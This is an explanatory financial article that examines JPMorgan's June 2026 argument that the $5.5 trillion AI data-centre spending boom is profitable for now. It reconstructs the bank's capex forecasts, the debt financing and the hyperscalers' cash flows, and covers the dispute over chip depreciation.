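# JPMorgan's June 2026 case that the $5.5 trillion AI spending boom is profitable for now

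## What JPMorgan claimed in June 2026

The AI spending boom of the mid-2020s is a rush to build data centres, which house the computers used to train and run artificial intelligence. In June 2026, analysts at the American bank JPMorgan Chase estimated that AI-related investment would reach $5.5 trillion through 2030, and they judged it profitable so far. Investors were then arguing about whether the boom was a bubble, and JPMorgan's view was, in effect, that it was not one yet.

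Accountants call this spending capital expenditure, or capex, because it buys assets that last for years. Here those assets are data centres, chips and power equipment. The largest spenders are the hyperscalers, the few companies with the biggest computing operations. The term usually covers Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the five in Axios' *Nvidia's plan for Wall Street could add fresh fuel* (2026). Some analysts use a different list, which changes the totals.

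Mislav Matejka, JPMorgan's head of global equity strategy, said in the podcast *2026 mid-year outlook* (J.P. Morgan, 2026) that the "AI trade" made up almost half the weight of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. The Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy with technology shares, had lost more than 4% in a month when the memory-chip maker Micron reported unexpectedly strong results on 24 June. The next morning, *Micron drives global tech stock rally as traders abandon their fear* (Edwards, 2026), in the business magazine Fortune, set Micron's results beside JPMorgan's forecast under a heading that began "It's not a bubble". Fortune published a fuller account of the bank's case, *What bubble?* (Estrada, 2026), the same day.

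### Three premises and a conclusion

The picture caption in Estrada's article gives the case in a single sentence, and the article's last paragraph supplies the conclusion. Laid out as an argument, it runs:

1. The hyperscalers are profitable.
2. The debt markets are holding, so that builders can still borrow on good terms.
3. The cycle has room to run, so that spending will go on growing.
4. Therefore the economics of AI spending hold, for now.

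This tidy form is Fortune's. The analysts' own statements are more scattered, and some of them are narrower than the premise they support.

JPMorgan analysts Tarek Hamid and Nathaniel Rosenbaum wrote in the bank's mid-year outlook, as quoted by Edwards, that "Hyperscalers remain remarkably profitable, with early returns on investment positive". Their first claim is that the companies as a whole earn a lot of money, which could come from advertising, shopping or ordinary software. Their second claim, which is harder to establish, is that the AI investment itself has begun to pay off.

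The bank's public evidence on debt comes from Stephen Dulake, co-head of global fundamental research, who discussed credit spreads in the podcast. A credit spread is the extra yield that a company's bond pays over a government bond of similar maturity to compensate lenders for risk. Dulake said that spreads had moved much less than other markets in the first half of 2026, because overall yields were high enough to keep institutional investors buying. He thought that spreads could widen a little, but doubted that they would widen a lot. He was describing company debt in general, not AI debt in particular. On AI debt, the Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported in *摩根大通预计到2030年 AI基础设施建设总花费将达5.5万亿美元* (2026) that JPMorgan's strategists had counted more than $300 billion of bonds linked to AI and data centres since the previous November. It added that the chipmaker Nvidia had just sold $25 billion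 of bonds and drawn orders for as much as $85 billion.

Fabio Bassi, the bank's head of cross-asset research, gave the clearest public statement of the third premise. He told the podcast that demand for computing remained strong and that AI capex was broadening. He said investors would eventually ask what return the spending had earned, but that this would not become "the compelling question in the second half of this year". His remark suggests that "for now" means about six months, whereas the spending forecast covers four and a half years. The conclusion can therefore be right about 2026 but give little indication of whether money spent in 2029 will be recovered.

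The first premise also supports the second. Estrada reported that the analysts see heavy borrowing as a choice, with companies taking on debt while it is cheap and keeping the option of reducing it later. If lenders grew wary, a hyperscaler could use cash from its own business or sell new shares. This argument is weaker for the neoclouds, younger and smaller companies such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out computing power for AI. According to the bond manager PIMCO, neoclouds have been borrowing in the high-yield market, where rating agencies see a greater risk of default.

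### The headline figures

JPMorgan's research notes are mostly closed to the public, so the figures below come from two Fortune articles on the bank's mid-year outlook: one by Estrada and a follow-up four days later, *AI spending boom accelerates as Big Tech pours trillions into infrastructure* (Estrada, 2026). Neither gives the bank's full list of hyperscalers.

| Measure | JPMorgan's figure | What the term means |
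|---|---|---|
| AI-related capex through 2030 | $5.5 trillion, up from $5.1 trillion | Spending on long-lasting assets |
| Debt for the build-out | $4.1 trillion | The part that builders would borrow |
| Hyperscaler capex | $650 billion in 2026, above $1.1 trillion in 2027 | The same kind of spending, by the largest companies only |
| Hyperscaler operating cash flow | Above $900 billion by 2027 | Cash that a business brings in during a period, before capex |
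| Loan-to-cost ratio | Above 85% on average, above 90% for some projects | The share of a project's cost that borrowed money pays for |
| High-grade bonds for data centres | More than $2.1 trillion over five years | Bonds that rating agencies judge unlikely to default |

A company can report a large profit and still run short of cash. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capex. Depreciation is the accounting charge that spreads an asset's cost over its assumed useful life. If a company pays $10 billion for chips and assumes they will last five years, its free cash flow falls by $10 billion at once, while its profit falls by only $2 billion a year.

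J.P. Morgan Asset Management, the bank's fund-management arm, calculated in *Insights on Artificial Intelligence* that capex took about 60% of operating cash flow at five hyperscalers in 2025. It expected capex to take essentially all of it in 2026 and to push the group's free cash flow below zero for the first time. "Profitable" in the first premise therefore cannot mean that the companies have cash left over after paying for their data centres.

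### Which document said what

Several JPMorgan publications from May and June 2026 have similar titles, and it is easy to credit one with the contents of another.

The $5.5 trillion figure comes from a credit research note of 16 June 2026 by a group of strategists that included Hamid, which 金融界 summarised the next day. The note revised a forecast that Hamid's team had made in November 2025. Bloomberg's *AI's $5 Trillion Cost Needs Every Debt Market, JPMorgan Says* (2025) reported that the strategists were then asking how data-centre builders could tap every capital market at once. The estimate thus began as a study of borrowing needs by debt specialists. News reports disagree about whether it covers only the hyperscalers or all AI spending.

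JPMorgan Global Research, which studies markets for the bank's investor clients, released its mid-year outlook on 24 June, according to the date in Estrada's follow-up. The outlook covers economies, shares, bonds, currencies and commodities, and includes a passage by Hamid and Rosenbaum with the AI forecast. Fortune's story is based on this document. Its title appears to be "The tug of war continues", which Structured Retail Products (2026), a trade publication, gives for a JPMorgan mid-year outlook on the same themes, without naming the division. JPMorgan's public website has the companion podcast, recorded between 15 and 24 June, with a full transcript. Anyone can use it to check the analysts' general reasoning about credit and AI demand, but the public depends on journalists who saw the research for the headline numbers.

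Two other arms of the bank also published outlooks, which J.P. Morgan (2026) lists on one web page. The first came from the Private Bank, which serves wealthy clients. In a press release of 11 May, J.P. Morgan Private Bank (2026) called the prevailing story about AI too pessimistic and predicted a continuing "super-cycle". The outlook itself, J.P. Morgan's *Promise and Pressure* (2026), carries a notice that readers should not regard it as a J.P. Morgan Research Report, but Cyprus Mail (2026) credited it to "the investment bank".

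J.P. Morgan Asset Management, which runs investment funds, followed on 15 June with the European edition of its outlook, *A temporary pause in economic strength* (2026).

In its chapter on technology, J.P. Morgan Asset Management (2026) put 2026 capex for five American hyperscalers at $697 billion, $47 billion more than Global Research's figure. Asset Management was citing estimates by analysts across the industry, while Hamid and Rosenbaum gave their own figure. A reader who took both as "JPMorgan's forecast" might think the bank had revised it within the month.

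### Three meanings of "bubble"

People who call AI a bubble can mean quite different things, and JPMorgan's premises do not meet them equally well.

Often they mean that investors are paying more for shares in AI companies than future profits will justify. The first premise helps here, since a company with large earnings is easier to value than one with none. But a very profitable company can still be overpriced, and none of the three premises mentions prices. JPMorgan's equity strategists discussed prices separately, and some were worried. Matejka said in the podcast that the "Magnificent 7", a group of very large American technology companies, had in March been at their cheapest in ten years. In the written outlook, however, Dubravko Lakos-Bujas and Bhupinder Singh warned that "2nd and 3rd order AI plays", meaning companies less directly involved in the boom, faced a high probability of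 a "flash-crash", a sudden steep fall. Edwards reported their warning in the same newsletter as the $5.5 trillion figure. The warning is compatible with the bank's view that the boom is profitable for now, because it concerns what speculators have paid for shares rather than what data centres earn.

A bubble can also be physical, in that companies may build more computing capacity than customers will ever pay for, whatever happens to share prices. The third premise, which forecasts more spending, and the first premise's claim that early returns are positive only partly answer this worry. Spending also rises before a glut, so the forecast counts against overbuilding only if paying customers are driving that spending. One sign of such customers is backlog, the revenue that customers have contracted for but the company has not yet earned. Estrada left the point open, noting that cloud providers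 report growing AI revenue while investors disagree about how long returns will take to catch up with the investment.

The third meaning concerns credit. If builders rely on a steady supply of new loans, the boom can fail because lenders withdraw, even if shares are fairly priced and data centres are busy. JPMorgan's second premise addresses this risk, but with evidence about the present. Narrow spreads and high loan-to-cost ratios show that lenders are willing to lend today. High ratios also leave owners with little protection against losses. If loans cover 90% of a project's cost, a 10% fall in its value wipes out the owners' stake.

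These problems can occur separately. If a hyperscaler overbuilds with its own cash, its shareholders lose money but lenders don't. Share prices can also halve while every data centre stays full.

### JPMorgan's own stake

JPMorgan earns fees from the boom that its analysts assess. The bank underwrites debt, arranging loans and bond sales for borrowers and finding the investors. In the month of the forecast, it led a $4.25 billion bond sale for Beacon Point, a Texas data centre owned by Hut 8. On its website, the bank reports that the bonds covered 95% of the project's cost, the highest share ever for a bond of this type. It also reports that they paid 1.65 percentage points more than US government debt, the narrowest spread on record for a data-centre construction bond. A tenant with a strong credit rating had already leased the whole site for 15 years. JPMorgan was also the sole underwriter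 of $9.6 billion in construction loans for a campus in Abilene, Texas, part of the Stargate project.

Deals like these help create the market conditions behind the second premise, and the forecast of trillions in further borrowing implies more of this business. Banks manage the conflict of interest by keeping analysts apart from the bankers who arrange deals. After the research scandals of the dot-com years, American regulators barred investment bankers from supervising analysts or setting their pay, first for research on shares and later for research on debt. At JPMorgan, research still shares a management line with sales, as Claudia Jury is global co-head of Sales & Research (J.P. Morgan, 2026). The separation from bankers makes it unlikely that one of them dictated the $5.5 trillion figure, but the bank still has an interest in clients buying AI bonds, which is a good reason to check its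 figures against outside sources.

The bankers were less sure about demand than Fortune's headline might suggest. Scott Wilcoxen, who heads JPMorgan's investment banking for digital infrastructure, said on the same web page that it was difficult to plan several years ahead because it was uncertain how, when and how far users' demand would turn into revenue. John Servidea, global co-head of investment-grade finance, said that limits on how much AI debt investors can hold were not yet a huge concern, though clients had begun to discuss them.

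## What the $5.5 trillion estimate counts

Analysts measure a data centre's size by the electric power it can draw, usually in megawatts. A gigawatt is a thousand megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Analysts can estimate the cost of an expansion by multiplying the number of gigawatts that companies will add by the cost of each gigawatt. JPMorgan's research notes are not public, but news reports about them give enough numbers to reconstruct most of that calculation.

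### Capacity and cost

In November 2025, Hamid's team assumed in its base case that builders would add 122 gigawatts of data-centre capacity between 2026 and 2030, according to Techstrong's *AI infrastructure demands 650 billion in annual revenue for viable returns*. InvestmentNews' *AI's $5T data-center boom will dip into every debt market, JPMorgan says* (2025) put the expected cost at at least $5 trillion and possibly $7 trillion. Later reports use $5.1 trillion as the November figure for comparison, which is about $42 billion per gigawatt.

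That result depends on what "capacity" means. The strategists also wrote about the difficulty of adding 150 gigawatts of power. The two numbers would be consistent if 122 gigawatts were available to the computers and the other 28 went to cooling and other overheads. Dividing the cost by 150 gigawatts gives only $34 million per megawatt.

By June 2026 the total had risen by $400 billion, or 8%. Estrada attributed the rise to greater capacity expansion and more debt financing, but neither Estrada nor 金融界 gave a new number of gigawatts. At November's cost per megawatt, $5.5 trillion would pay for about 132 gigawatts, 10 more than before. The actual number may be lower, because some of the extra money may reflect higher prices. J.P. Morgan lists expensive memory chips and shortages of electrical gear and skilled labour among the industry's problems. If capacity had not changed, the cost would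 have risen to $45 million per megawatt.

Borrowing can let builders construct more data centres, though in itself it adds little to the cost of each one beyond interest during construction. *摩根大通：与AI相关的债券发行预计未来数年将保持火热* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (东方财富网), reported that JPMorgan's analysts thought loans covering 85% of project costs could push total spending up to $5.5 trillion.

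The capacity forecast is also the part most exposed to physical limits. In November, buyers of natural gas turbines were already waiting three or four years for delivery. David Linthicum, a former chief cloud strategy officer at the consultancy Deloitte, told CNBC in June that companies seemed likely to build about half of what they had planned. Building half of the 122 gigawatts at the same cost per gigawatt would cost about $2.6 trillion. Linthicum's estimate was an impression based partly on data about construction starts, and JPMorgan's base case may already allow for many cancelled projects. Still, spending could fall far short of the forecast even if demand for AI stayed strong.

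### Whose spending it is

金融界 wrote that the hyperscalers would spend the $5.5 trillion, while Estrada described the figure as total global AI-related capital expenditure.

The broader reading, that the estimate covers more than hyperscaler spending, has better support. The Techstrong article described the November estimate as worldwide investment in data centres and AI infrastructure, and 东方财富网 called the June figure total AI spending. Jackson and Liu (2026), two analysts at the bank's fund-management arm, reached a similar figure in *Can credit markets absorb the AI buildout?* They put the full cost at roughly $5 trillion through 2030, including data-centre developers and semiconductor investment, and counted the usual five hyperscalers separately.

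Hut 8's whole Beacon Point project costs about $4.5 billion, judging by the bond sale that JPMorgan led. That sum should be included in a count of all AI spending, but it would be left out of a count of what hyperscalers build for themselves, because Hut 8 is the builder.

The $650 billion in capex that JPMorgan expected from hyperscalers in 2026 only partly overlaps with the AI total. Amazon's capex, for example, also includes warehouses and delivery equipment, which would not normally count as AI infrastructure.

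### Why the outlook also cites $15 million per megawatt

Estrada's account of the outlook includes a figure of $15 million invested per megawatt, about a third of the $42 million above. The figure appears in a remark about how the stock market values expansion, with no explanation of what the money buys. It cannot be the full cost used in the forecast, because at that rate $5.5 trillion would pay for about 367 gigawatts, three times the November base case.

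Chips account for most of the difference. Hamid's June note divided AI spending into chips and what he called "data center box capex", the more general infrastructure around them. According to CNBC's *The AI trade could shift back in Nvidia's favor* (2026), he expected chips to grow from roughly half of annual spending to 60% by 2030. The bank also forecast more than $3 trillion of financing for chips and essential hardware over five years. That leaves less than $2.5 trillion for everything else, or at most about $19 million to $20 million per megawatt, depending on whether the capacity is 132 or 122 gigawatts.

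As an outside check, the property firm JLL expected the world to add about 100 gigawatts of data center capacity between 2026 and 2030, according to w.media's *Global DC capacity to go up by 100 GW* (2026). JLL expected this to create $1.2 trillion of real-estate value, or $12 million per megawatt. It put the total investment required at $3 trillion, or $30 million per megawatt.

The $15 million per megawatt figure falls between these two estimates of the cost without chips, so it almost certainly excludes chips. A developer would also use a figure like this, since tenants that lease a finished data centre usually bring their own computers. The two JPMorgan numbers are compatible, but multiplying 122 gigawatts by $15 million per megawatt gives $1.8 trillion, which leaves out most of the total cost.

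The $42 million figure only approximates the price of a new megawatt, because some of the $5.5 trillion would maintain existing capacity by replacing chips in old data centres. Chips can wear out or become obsolete within a few years, while buildings and heavy equipment can last for decades. Hamid expected replacement demand to help chip financing grow into 2030.

### The implied path from year to year

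The reports say the estimate runs "through 2030" but don't give a first year. The November figures suggest that it starts in 2026. Techstrong reported that annual funding needs would grow from about $700 billion in 2026 to more than $1.4 trillion by 2030. If they grew steadily between those amounts, at about 19% a year, the five years would total $5.1 trillion, which matches the November total. If the estimate does start in 2026, companies had already spent part of the $5.5 trillion when JPMorgan published it in June.

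The June figures follow a different path, with hyperscaler capex of $650 billion in 2026 and $1.1 trillion in 2027. That would leave $3.75 trillion for 2028 through 2030, an average of $1.25 trillion a year. In the table, the June figures for 2026 and 2027 and the November figures for 2026 and 2030 come from the news reports. The other figures assume steady growth.

| Year | November 2025 estimate | June 2026 estimate |
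|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $700 billion | $650 billion |
| 2027 | $830 billion | $1,100 billion |
| 2028 | $990 billion | $1,170 billion |
| 2029 | $1,180 billion | $1,250 billion |
| 2030 | $1,400 billion | $1,330 billion |
| Total | $5,100 billion | $5,500 billion |

In the June column, spending grows by 69% in 2027 and then by about 6.5% a year, so the revision moved spending earlier without raising the level projected for 2030.

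A weakness of this calculation is that it subtracts hyperscaler capex from a total for all AI spending. Hamid's chip forecasts provide a separate test. He expected chip spending to be $340 billion in 2026, about half of all AI spending, and about $800 billion in 2030, or 60%. Those figures imply total AI spending of $680 billion in 2026 and $1.33 trillion in 2030, both very close to the June column.

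The least certain year is still 2027. If AI spending that year totalled $1.2 trillion, with developers and neoclouds adding to the hyperscalers' spending, the rest of the $5.5 trillion would leave no room for growth through 2030. A total of $1 trillion would leave room for growth of about 13% a year. In every version, growth slows sharply after 2027. Hamid wrote in June that data-centre financing would probably stabilise around 2028. By November 2026 he and Rosenbaum expected growth in quarterly capex to slow sharply or stop by early 2028, according to 东方财富网's *AI资本开支狂飙进入尾声？* (2026).

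JPMorgan's June numbers support the premise that the cycle "has room to run" if that means several more years of very high spending, but they support only about one more year of very fast growth. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said in May that AI spending was on track to reach $3 trillion to $4 trillion a year by the end of the decade, more than twice what JPMorgan's figures imply for 2030. Nvidia sells the chips, so it has an interest in high forecasts, and it may also count more kinds of spending.

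### Why estimates for 2026 ranged from $650 billion to $820 billion

In mid-2026, JPMorgan's $650 billion forecast for that year's spending was the lowest of several prominent ones. Some of the others covered more companies, but most of the difference came from rising estimates for the same five.

The industry-wide forecast was $697 billion in mid-June, up $173 billion since the start of the year, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *The AI investment boom is reshaping stock market winners* (2026), which implies a January forecast of about $524 billion. Buchbinder (2026), in *What AI’s Next Act Might Look Like*, written for the brokerage LPL, used 30 June data to put the five companies on track for more than $750 billion. J.P. Morgan Private Bank strategists Gupta and Roberts (2026), in *AI’s next act doesn’t have to choose*, reported that Bloomberg's consensus had reached $791 billion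 by 3 August. The forecast therefore rose by about half in seven months, although no company was added to the list.

Companies' own spending plans drove much of the increase in the estimate. Hyperscalers update their spending guidance when they publish quarterly results, and analysts adjust their forecasts to match. Chase's *Is it all one big AI trade?* (2026) said in July that the estimate seemed to rise every earnings season. Microsoft alone expected to invest about $190 billion in calendar 2026, roughly $72 billion (61%) more than the year before.

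Guidance probably does not explain the whole gap between $697 billion and $750 billion, because four of the five companies do not normally report results in the second half of June. The two sources may have used different analysts, or treated Oracle differently, since its financial year ends on 31 May and "2026" can therefore cover different months for Oracle than for the others.

The $650 billion figure looks like an older count of the same group. AdvisorAnalyst's *Stock market outlook* (2026) gives the same sum for the five companies' committed spending on data centres during the year. Without JPMorgan's own list of companies, the match is suggestive but not conclusive. Nvidia's sales also suggest that the bank's 2026 figures were low. Its revenue of $81.6 billion in one quarter is equivalent to $326 billion a year, almost as much as Hamid's $340 billion for AI chips from all suppliers.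 Not all of Nvidia's revenue comes from AI chips, but the total was growing by 85% a year.

The Swiss bank UBS measured different spending. In June it forecast AI-related capex of about $820 billion for 2026, according to the markets site investingLive. UBS's *Wired for growth* describes an earlier forecast in the series as a "global aggregate", so the June figure should include spending outside the five American companies and leave out their warehouses.

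| Estimate | Date | Capex in 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Global Research, reported by Estrada | 24 June | $650 billion | Hyperscalers, companies not listed |
| J.P. Morgan Asset Management | 15 June | $697 billion | Five American companies |
| Buchbinder | 30 June | More than $750 billion | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle |
| Gupta and Roberts | 3 August | $791 billion | The same five |
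| UBS, reported by investingLive | June | $820 billion | AI-related spending worldwide |

JPMorgan's and UBS's figures differ by $170 billion. If JPMorgan's hyperscalers are the usual five, about $100 billion of that is the difference between its figure and LPL's for the same companies, which reflects newer guidance and differences between analysts. The remaining $70 billion or so is the net effect of UBS's different scope, which adds some companies and excludes some kinds of spending.

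UBS's own revisions were much larger than that. Its November 2025 report, *Robust fundamentals justify higher AI capex*, forecast $571 billion for 2026, and the bank added $249 billion to that in about seven months. Part of the increase came from a higher 2025 base rather than faster growth. The June forecast was a 68% increase on the year before, which implies about $488 billion for 2025, while in November UBS had expected $423 billion. Either companies spent more in 2025 than UBS had foreseen, or UBS widened its definition.

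These differences affect the $5.5 trillion less than they affect the apparent speed of the boom. UBS expected $990 billion in 2027, less than JPMorgan's $1.1 trillion, so the banks' two-year totals were only about 3% apart. But spending would have to grow 69% to reach $1.1 trillion in 2027 from a starting figure of $650 billion, and only 39% from August's $791 billion.

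## In what sense the hyperscalers are profitable

JPMorgan forecast in June that the hyperscalers would spend more on capex in 2027 than their businesses bring in, yet it called them profitable. Both statements can be true because "profitable" can refer to several measures, and a company that is building quickly can look excellent on one and poor on another.

### Four measures of the same company

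Net income is what newspapers usually mean by profit. It is revenue minus costs, counting depreciation instead of capex, and it includes gains and losses on stakes in other companies. Operating cash flow leaves out capex, while free cash flow subtracts it in full. The return on AI investment compares the extra profit from AI data centres with what they cost. That return matters most to the argument about a bubble but is the hardest to find in a company's accounts.

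Amazon (2026) published results in October that look very different depending on the measure.

| Measure | Amazon, year to September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Net income | $134.7 billion |
| Operating cash flow | $168.3 billion |
| Free cash flow | −$42.4 billion |
| Return on the AI investment | Not reported |

The net income figure adds the two later quarters to the $90.8 billion Amazon earned in the year to March 2026, bringing the total forward to September. Much of it has little to do with Amazon's own operations. In the June quarter, Amazon recorded $53.4 billion of other income before tax, mainly because of its stake in the AI developer Anthropic. J.P. Morgan Wealth Management's *S&P 500 earnings* (2026) put earnings growth for the index at 50.4% in that quarter and advised investors to separate one-time gains from repeatable profits.

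JPMorgan's evidence for the first premise is a forecast of more than $900 billion in operating cash flow by 2027, which Estrada cited to support the statement that profitability "remains intact." Strong operating cash flow is good evidence that a company can pay its interest and survive an expensive mistake. It is much weaker evidence that AI is profitable, because it excludes the cost of the chips and covers each company's whole business.

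The group's 2027 capex of more than $1.1 trillion would exceed its $900 billion of operating cash flow by about $200 billion. The gap is approximate because the bank gave both numbers as minimums, and it excludes dividends and share buybacks. Microsoft alone returned $10.2 billion to shareholders in the September quarter, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*, or about $41 billion at an annual rate. 金融界 reported a fallback in which hyperscalers would replace debt with operating cash flow. In 2027 that would work only if they also cut capex, because capex would already take all of that cash.

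### How profit can rise while cash runs out

Companies record capex as an expense gradually, through depreciation. Suppose a group of companies buys $600 billion of servers at the start of a year and earns $400 billion a year before depreciation and tax. Its free cash flow that year is minus $200 billion, however long it assumes the servers will last. If it assumes six years, it charges $100 billion of depreciation and reports a profit of $300 billion. If it assumes three years, it charges $200 billion and reports a profit of $200 billion.

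The choice matters more when the group keeps buying. The next table assumes another $600 billion of servers at the start of every year.

| Year | Depreciation with six-year lives | Depreciation with three-year lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 billion | $200 billion |
| 2 | $200 billion | $400 billion |
| 3 | $300 billion | $600 billion |
| 4 | $400 billion | $600 billion |
| 5 | $500 billion | $600 billion |
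| 6 | $600 billion | $600 billion |

The difference is largest in the third year, when the longer life adds $300 billion to reported profit, and it disappears by the sixth. A long assumed life therefore raises reported profit most in the early years of a boom. But if the first year's servers turn out to be worthless after three years, the group must write off the remaining $300 billion of their cost at once.

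How long servers actually last does affect cash. To keep $600 billion of servers running indefinitely, the group must spend an average of $100 billion a year on replacements if the servers last six years, or $200 billion if they last three.

Alphabet's capex, for example, has grown far beyond its depreciation. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet reported spending $51.4 billion on property and equipment but only $8.4 billion in depreciation on them (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Capex had grown 114% in a year and depreciation 49%. Even if Alphabet stopped increasing its spending, its depreciation would keep rising for years as the new equipment entered service.

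### The dispute over chip lifetimes

Michael Burry, the investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, made depreciation a central part of the bubble argument. In November 2025 he argued on X that the big technology companies were overstating their profits by assuming unrealistically long lives for chips and servers, even though Nvidia releases a new generation of chips every two or three years. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and that by 2028 this would inflate Oracle's earnings by about 27% and Meta's by about 21%.

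Nvidia replied in a memo to analysts that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years because the chips remain useful that long in practice. It cited its 2020 A100 chip, which customers still used heavily. Nvidia has an obvious interest in the answer. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, sounded more wary in an interview the same month, saying that he had not wanted Microsoft to be stuck with four or five years of depreciation on one generation of chips.

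The companies have both lengthened and shortened the assumed lives of their equipment. Microsoft lengthened the assumed life of its servers from four years to six in 2022, and Alphabet did the same in 2023. Those decisions came before most of the AI spending and were based largely on experience with ordinary servers. In January 2025, Meta lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers to five and a half years. That same month, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers and networking equipment from six years to five. Its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* attribute the change to faster technological development, particularly in AI, and put the extra depreciation at $1.4 billion for 2025.

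Rental prices offer an outside check, since an obsolete chip should be hard to rent out. In June 2025, Amazon Web Services cut its prices for several kinds of Nvidia chip by up to 45%, including the H100, which it had begun renting out two years earlier. But Michael Intrator, the chief executive of CoreWeave, said that November that when one customer's contract for H100s ended, another took them at 95% of the original price. After two years, a six-year schedule leaves two-thirds of a chip's cost on the books, and a three-year schedule leaves one-third. Amazon's price cut suggests a value between the two, while CoreWeave's contract supports the longer life.

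Demand in 2026 also favours the longer life. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said in October that customers were taking new capacity almost as fast as the company installed it, according to D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. But in a shortage, customers will rent old chips because they can't get new ones. The longer life will be harder to justify when supply catches up and old chips have to compete with new ones that do more work for the same electricity.

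The dispute is becoming more important because companies are spending a larger share of their money on chips. About 75% of Microsoft's $45.2 billion capex in the September quarter, or about $34 billion, went on short-lived assets such as processors, up from 50% a year earlier, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026). Four quarters of such spending would add about $23 billion to annual depreciation if the assets were depreciated over six years, or $45 billion over three. The difference is about 12% of Microsoft's operating income at its current rate, so shorter lives would reduce its profit but leave most of it.

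Burry's $176 billion estimate averages about $59 billion a year, less than the roughly $94 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together earned in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But spending plans have risen sharply since November 2025, and the amount of depreciation in dispute has risen with them.

### The third quarter of 2026

Four of the five companies usually counted as hyperscalers reported their July to September results in the second half of October. The fifth, Oracle, has quarters that end in different months. Three of the four had spent more cash than they brought in. In the table, Microsoft's figures cover an earlier quarter and come from the cash-flow statement in its *Earnings Release FY26 Q3*, and Amazon's cover a full year.

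| Company | Period | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | July to September 2026 | $42.3 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | July to September 2026 | $32.8 billion | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| Amazon | Year to September 2026 | $168.3 billion | $210.7 billion | −$42.4 billion |
| Microsoft | January to March 2026 | $46.7 billion | $30.9 billion | $15.8 billion |

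Amazon comes closest to combining record profit with falling cash flow. Its operating margin in the quarter was 13.9%, its highest ever. But its free cash flow over the preceding twelve months fell from $14.8 billion in September 2025 to $1.2 billion in March 2026, as Amazon reported in the spring, then to minus $7.6 billion in June and minus $42.4 billion in September. Operating cash flow grew 29% over the year, but capex grew much faster. It reached $75.9 billion in the third quarter, and Amazon expects a significant increase in 2027, according to 鲍奕龙 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. Jassy told investors that the company could afford the spending.

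At Alphabet, operating income rose 30% while operating cash flow fell 13%. Rijo traced most of the difference to working capital, which includes cash tied up in unpaid customer bills and unsold goods. Alphabet's inventory grew from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in nine months. The company did not explain the increase, but it has begun selling complete systems built around its own AI chips (TPUs). If those systems account for the increase, some of Alphabet's AI spending now reduces operating cash flow instead of appearing as capex.

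Operating cash flow can also make a business look healthier than it is. Alphabet paid staff $8.6 billion in shares during the quarter. Operating cash flow excludes that cost because no cash left the company, but the new shares dilute existing owners. To meet its 2026 spending plan, Alphabet needs to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the final quarter. Its operating cash flow would have to rise by about half from the third-quarter level to cover even the lower figure.

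Meta's net income is a poor guide to its business. It rose 264% to $9.9 billion, according to Who Reports Today's *META earnings date & Q3 2026 results* (2026), but only because a tax charge had taken 87% of pre-tax profit a year earlier. Operating income, which excludes tax, fell 37% to $13.0 billion, according to Meta (2026). Legal settlements caused part of that fall, according to Gerut's *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (2026). Meta's capex slightly exceeded its operating cash flow. EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026) gives capex of $34.9 billion, and EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026) gives negative free cash flow of $2.1 billion, which together imply the operating cash flow in the table.

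Alphabet's net income, by contrast, understates the profitability of its business. It fell 24%, largely because Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on shares in other companies, after gaining $10.7 billion a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

Microsoft is the exception on cash. Its free cash flow was $19.6 billion in the June quarter, according to The Star's *Microsoft sees strong cash flow, lower capex* (2026), and stayed positive in September. In the March quarter, free cash flow covered all $11.4 billion of dividends and buybacks, with $4.4 billion left over. Microsoft gets some equipment through finance leases, which spread the payments over several years. It counts that equipment as capex immediately, but the lease payments do not reduce free cash flow as usually calculated, so free cash flow somewhat overstates the cash left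 after paying for equipment. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) described a widening financial gap between Microsoft and rivals that depend more on outside capital.

JPMorgan forecasts that the hyperscalers' operating cash flow will pass $900 billion in 2027. At recent rates, the four companies generate about $655 billion a year, so they would need growth of nearly 40% in little more than a year, or somewhat less if the bank's group includes Oracle. Amazon's 29% annual growth would be about fast enough if all four matched it, but Alphabet's operating cash flow grew only 13% over the first nine months of 2026.

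In June, JPMorgan forecast 2026 capex of $650 billion for the whole group. The four companies now plan to spend between $740 billion and $760 billion, counting Microsoft's July forecast of $190 billion. If operating cash flow falls short in 2027 or capex again exceeds the bank's forecast, the gap will be wider than $200 billion.

### What the AI investment itself earns

JPMorgan's analysts said early returns on AI investment were positive, but Estrada's account of the outlook gives no rate of return. The closest public evidence comes from the cloud divisions of Amazon and Alphabet, though they sell ordinary computing as well as AI.

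Fortune (2026) reported that AWS's operating margin widened from 32.9% to 39.4% in the year to June. Its operating income in the June quarter was $16.6 billion. Multiplied by four, that is about 30% of the $223 billion of property and equipment AWS owned at the end of March, an excellent return before tax. But this return is an average across profitable older services and new AI data centres.

A better measure is the profit that the latest spending has added. AWS earned $17.8 billion in the September quarter, an increase of $6.4 billion from a year earlier, or about $26 billion at an annual rate. Amazon spent $210.7 billion on property and equipment over the same year, so the added annual profit is about 12% of that spending. The same calculation for Google Cloud gives 19%, from about $30 billion of additional annual profit and $160 billion of capex.

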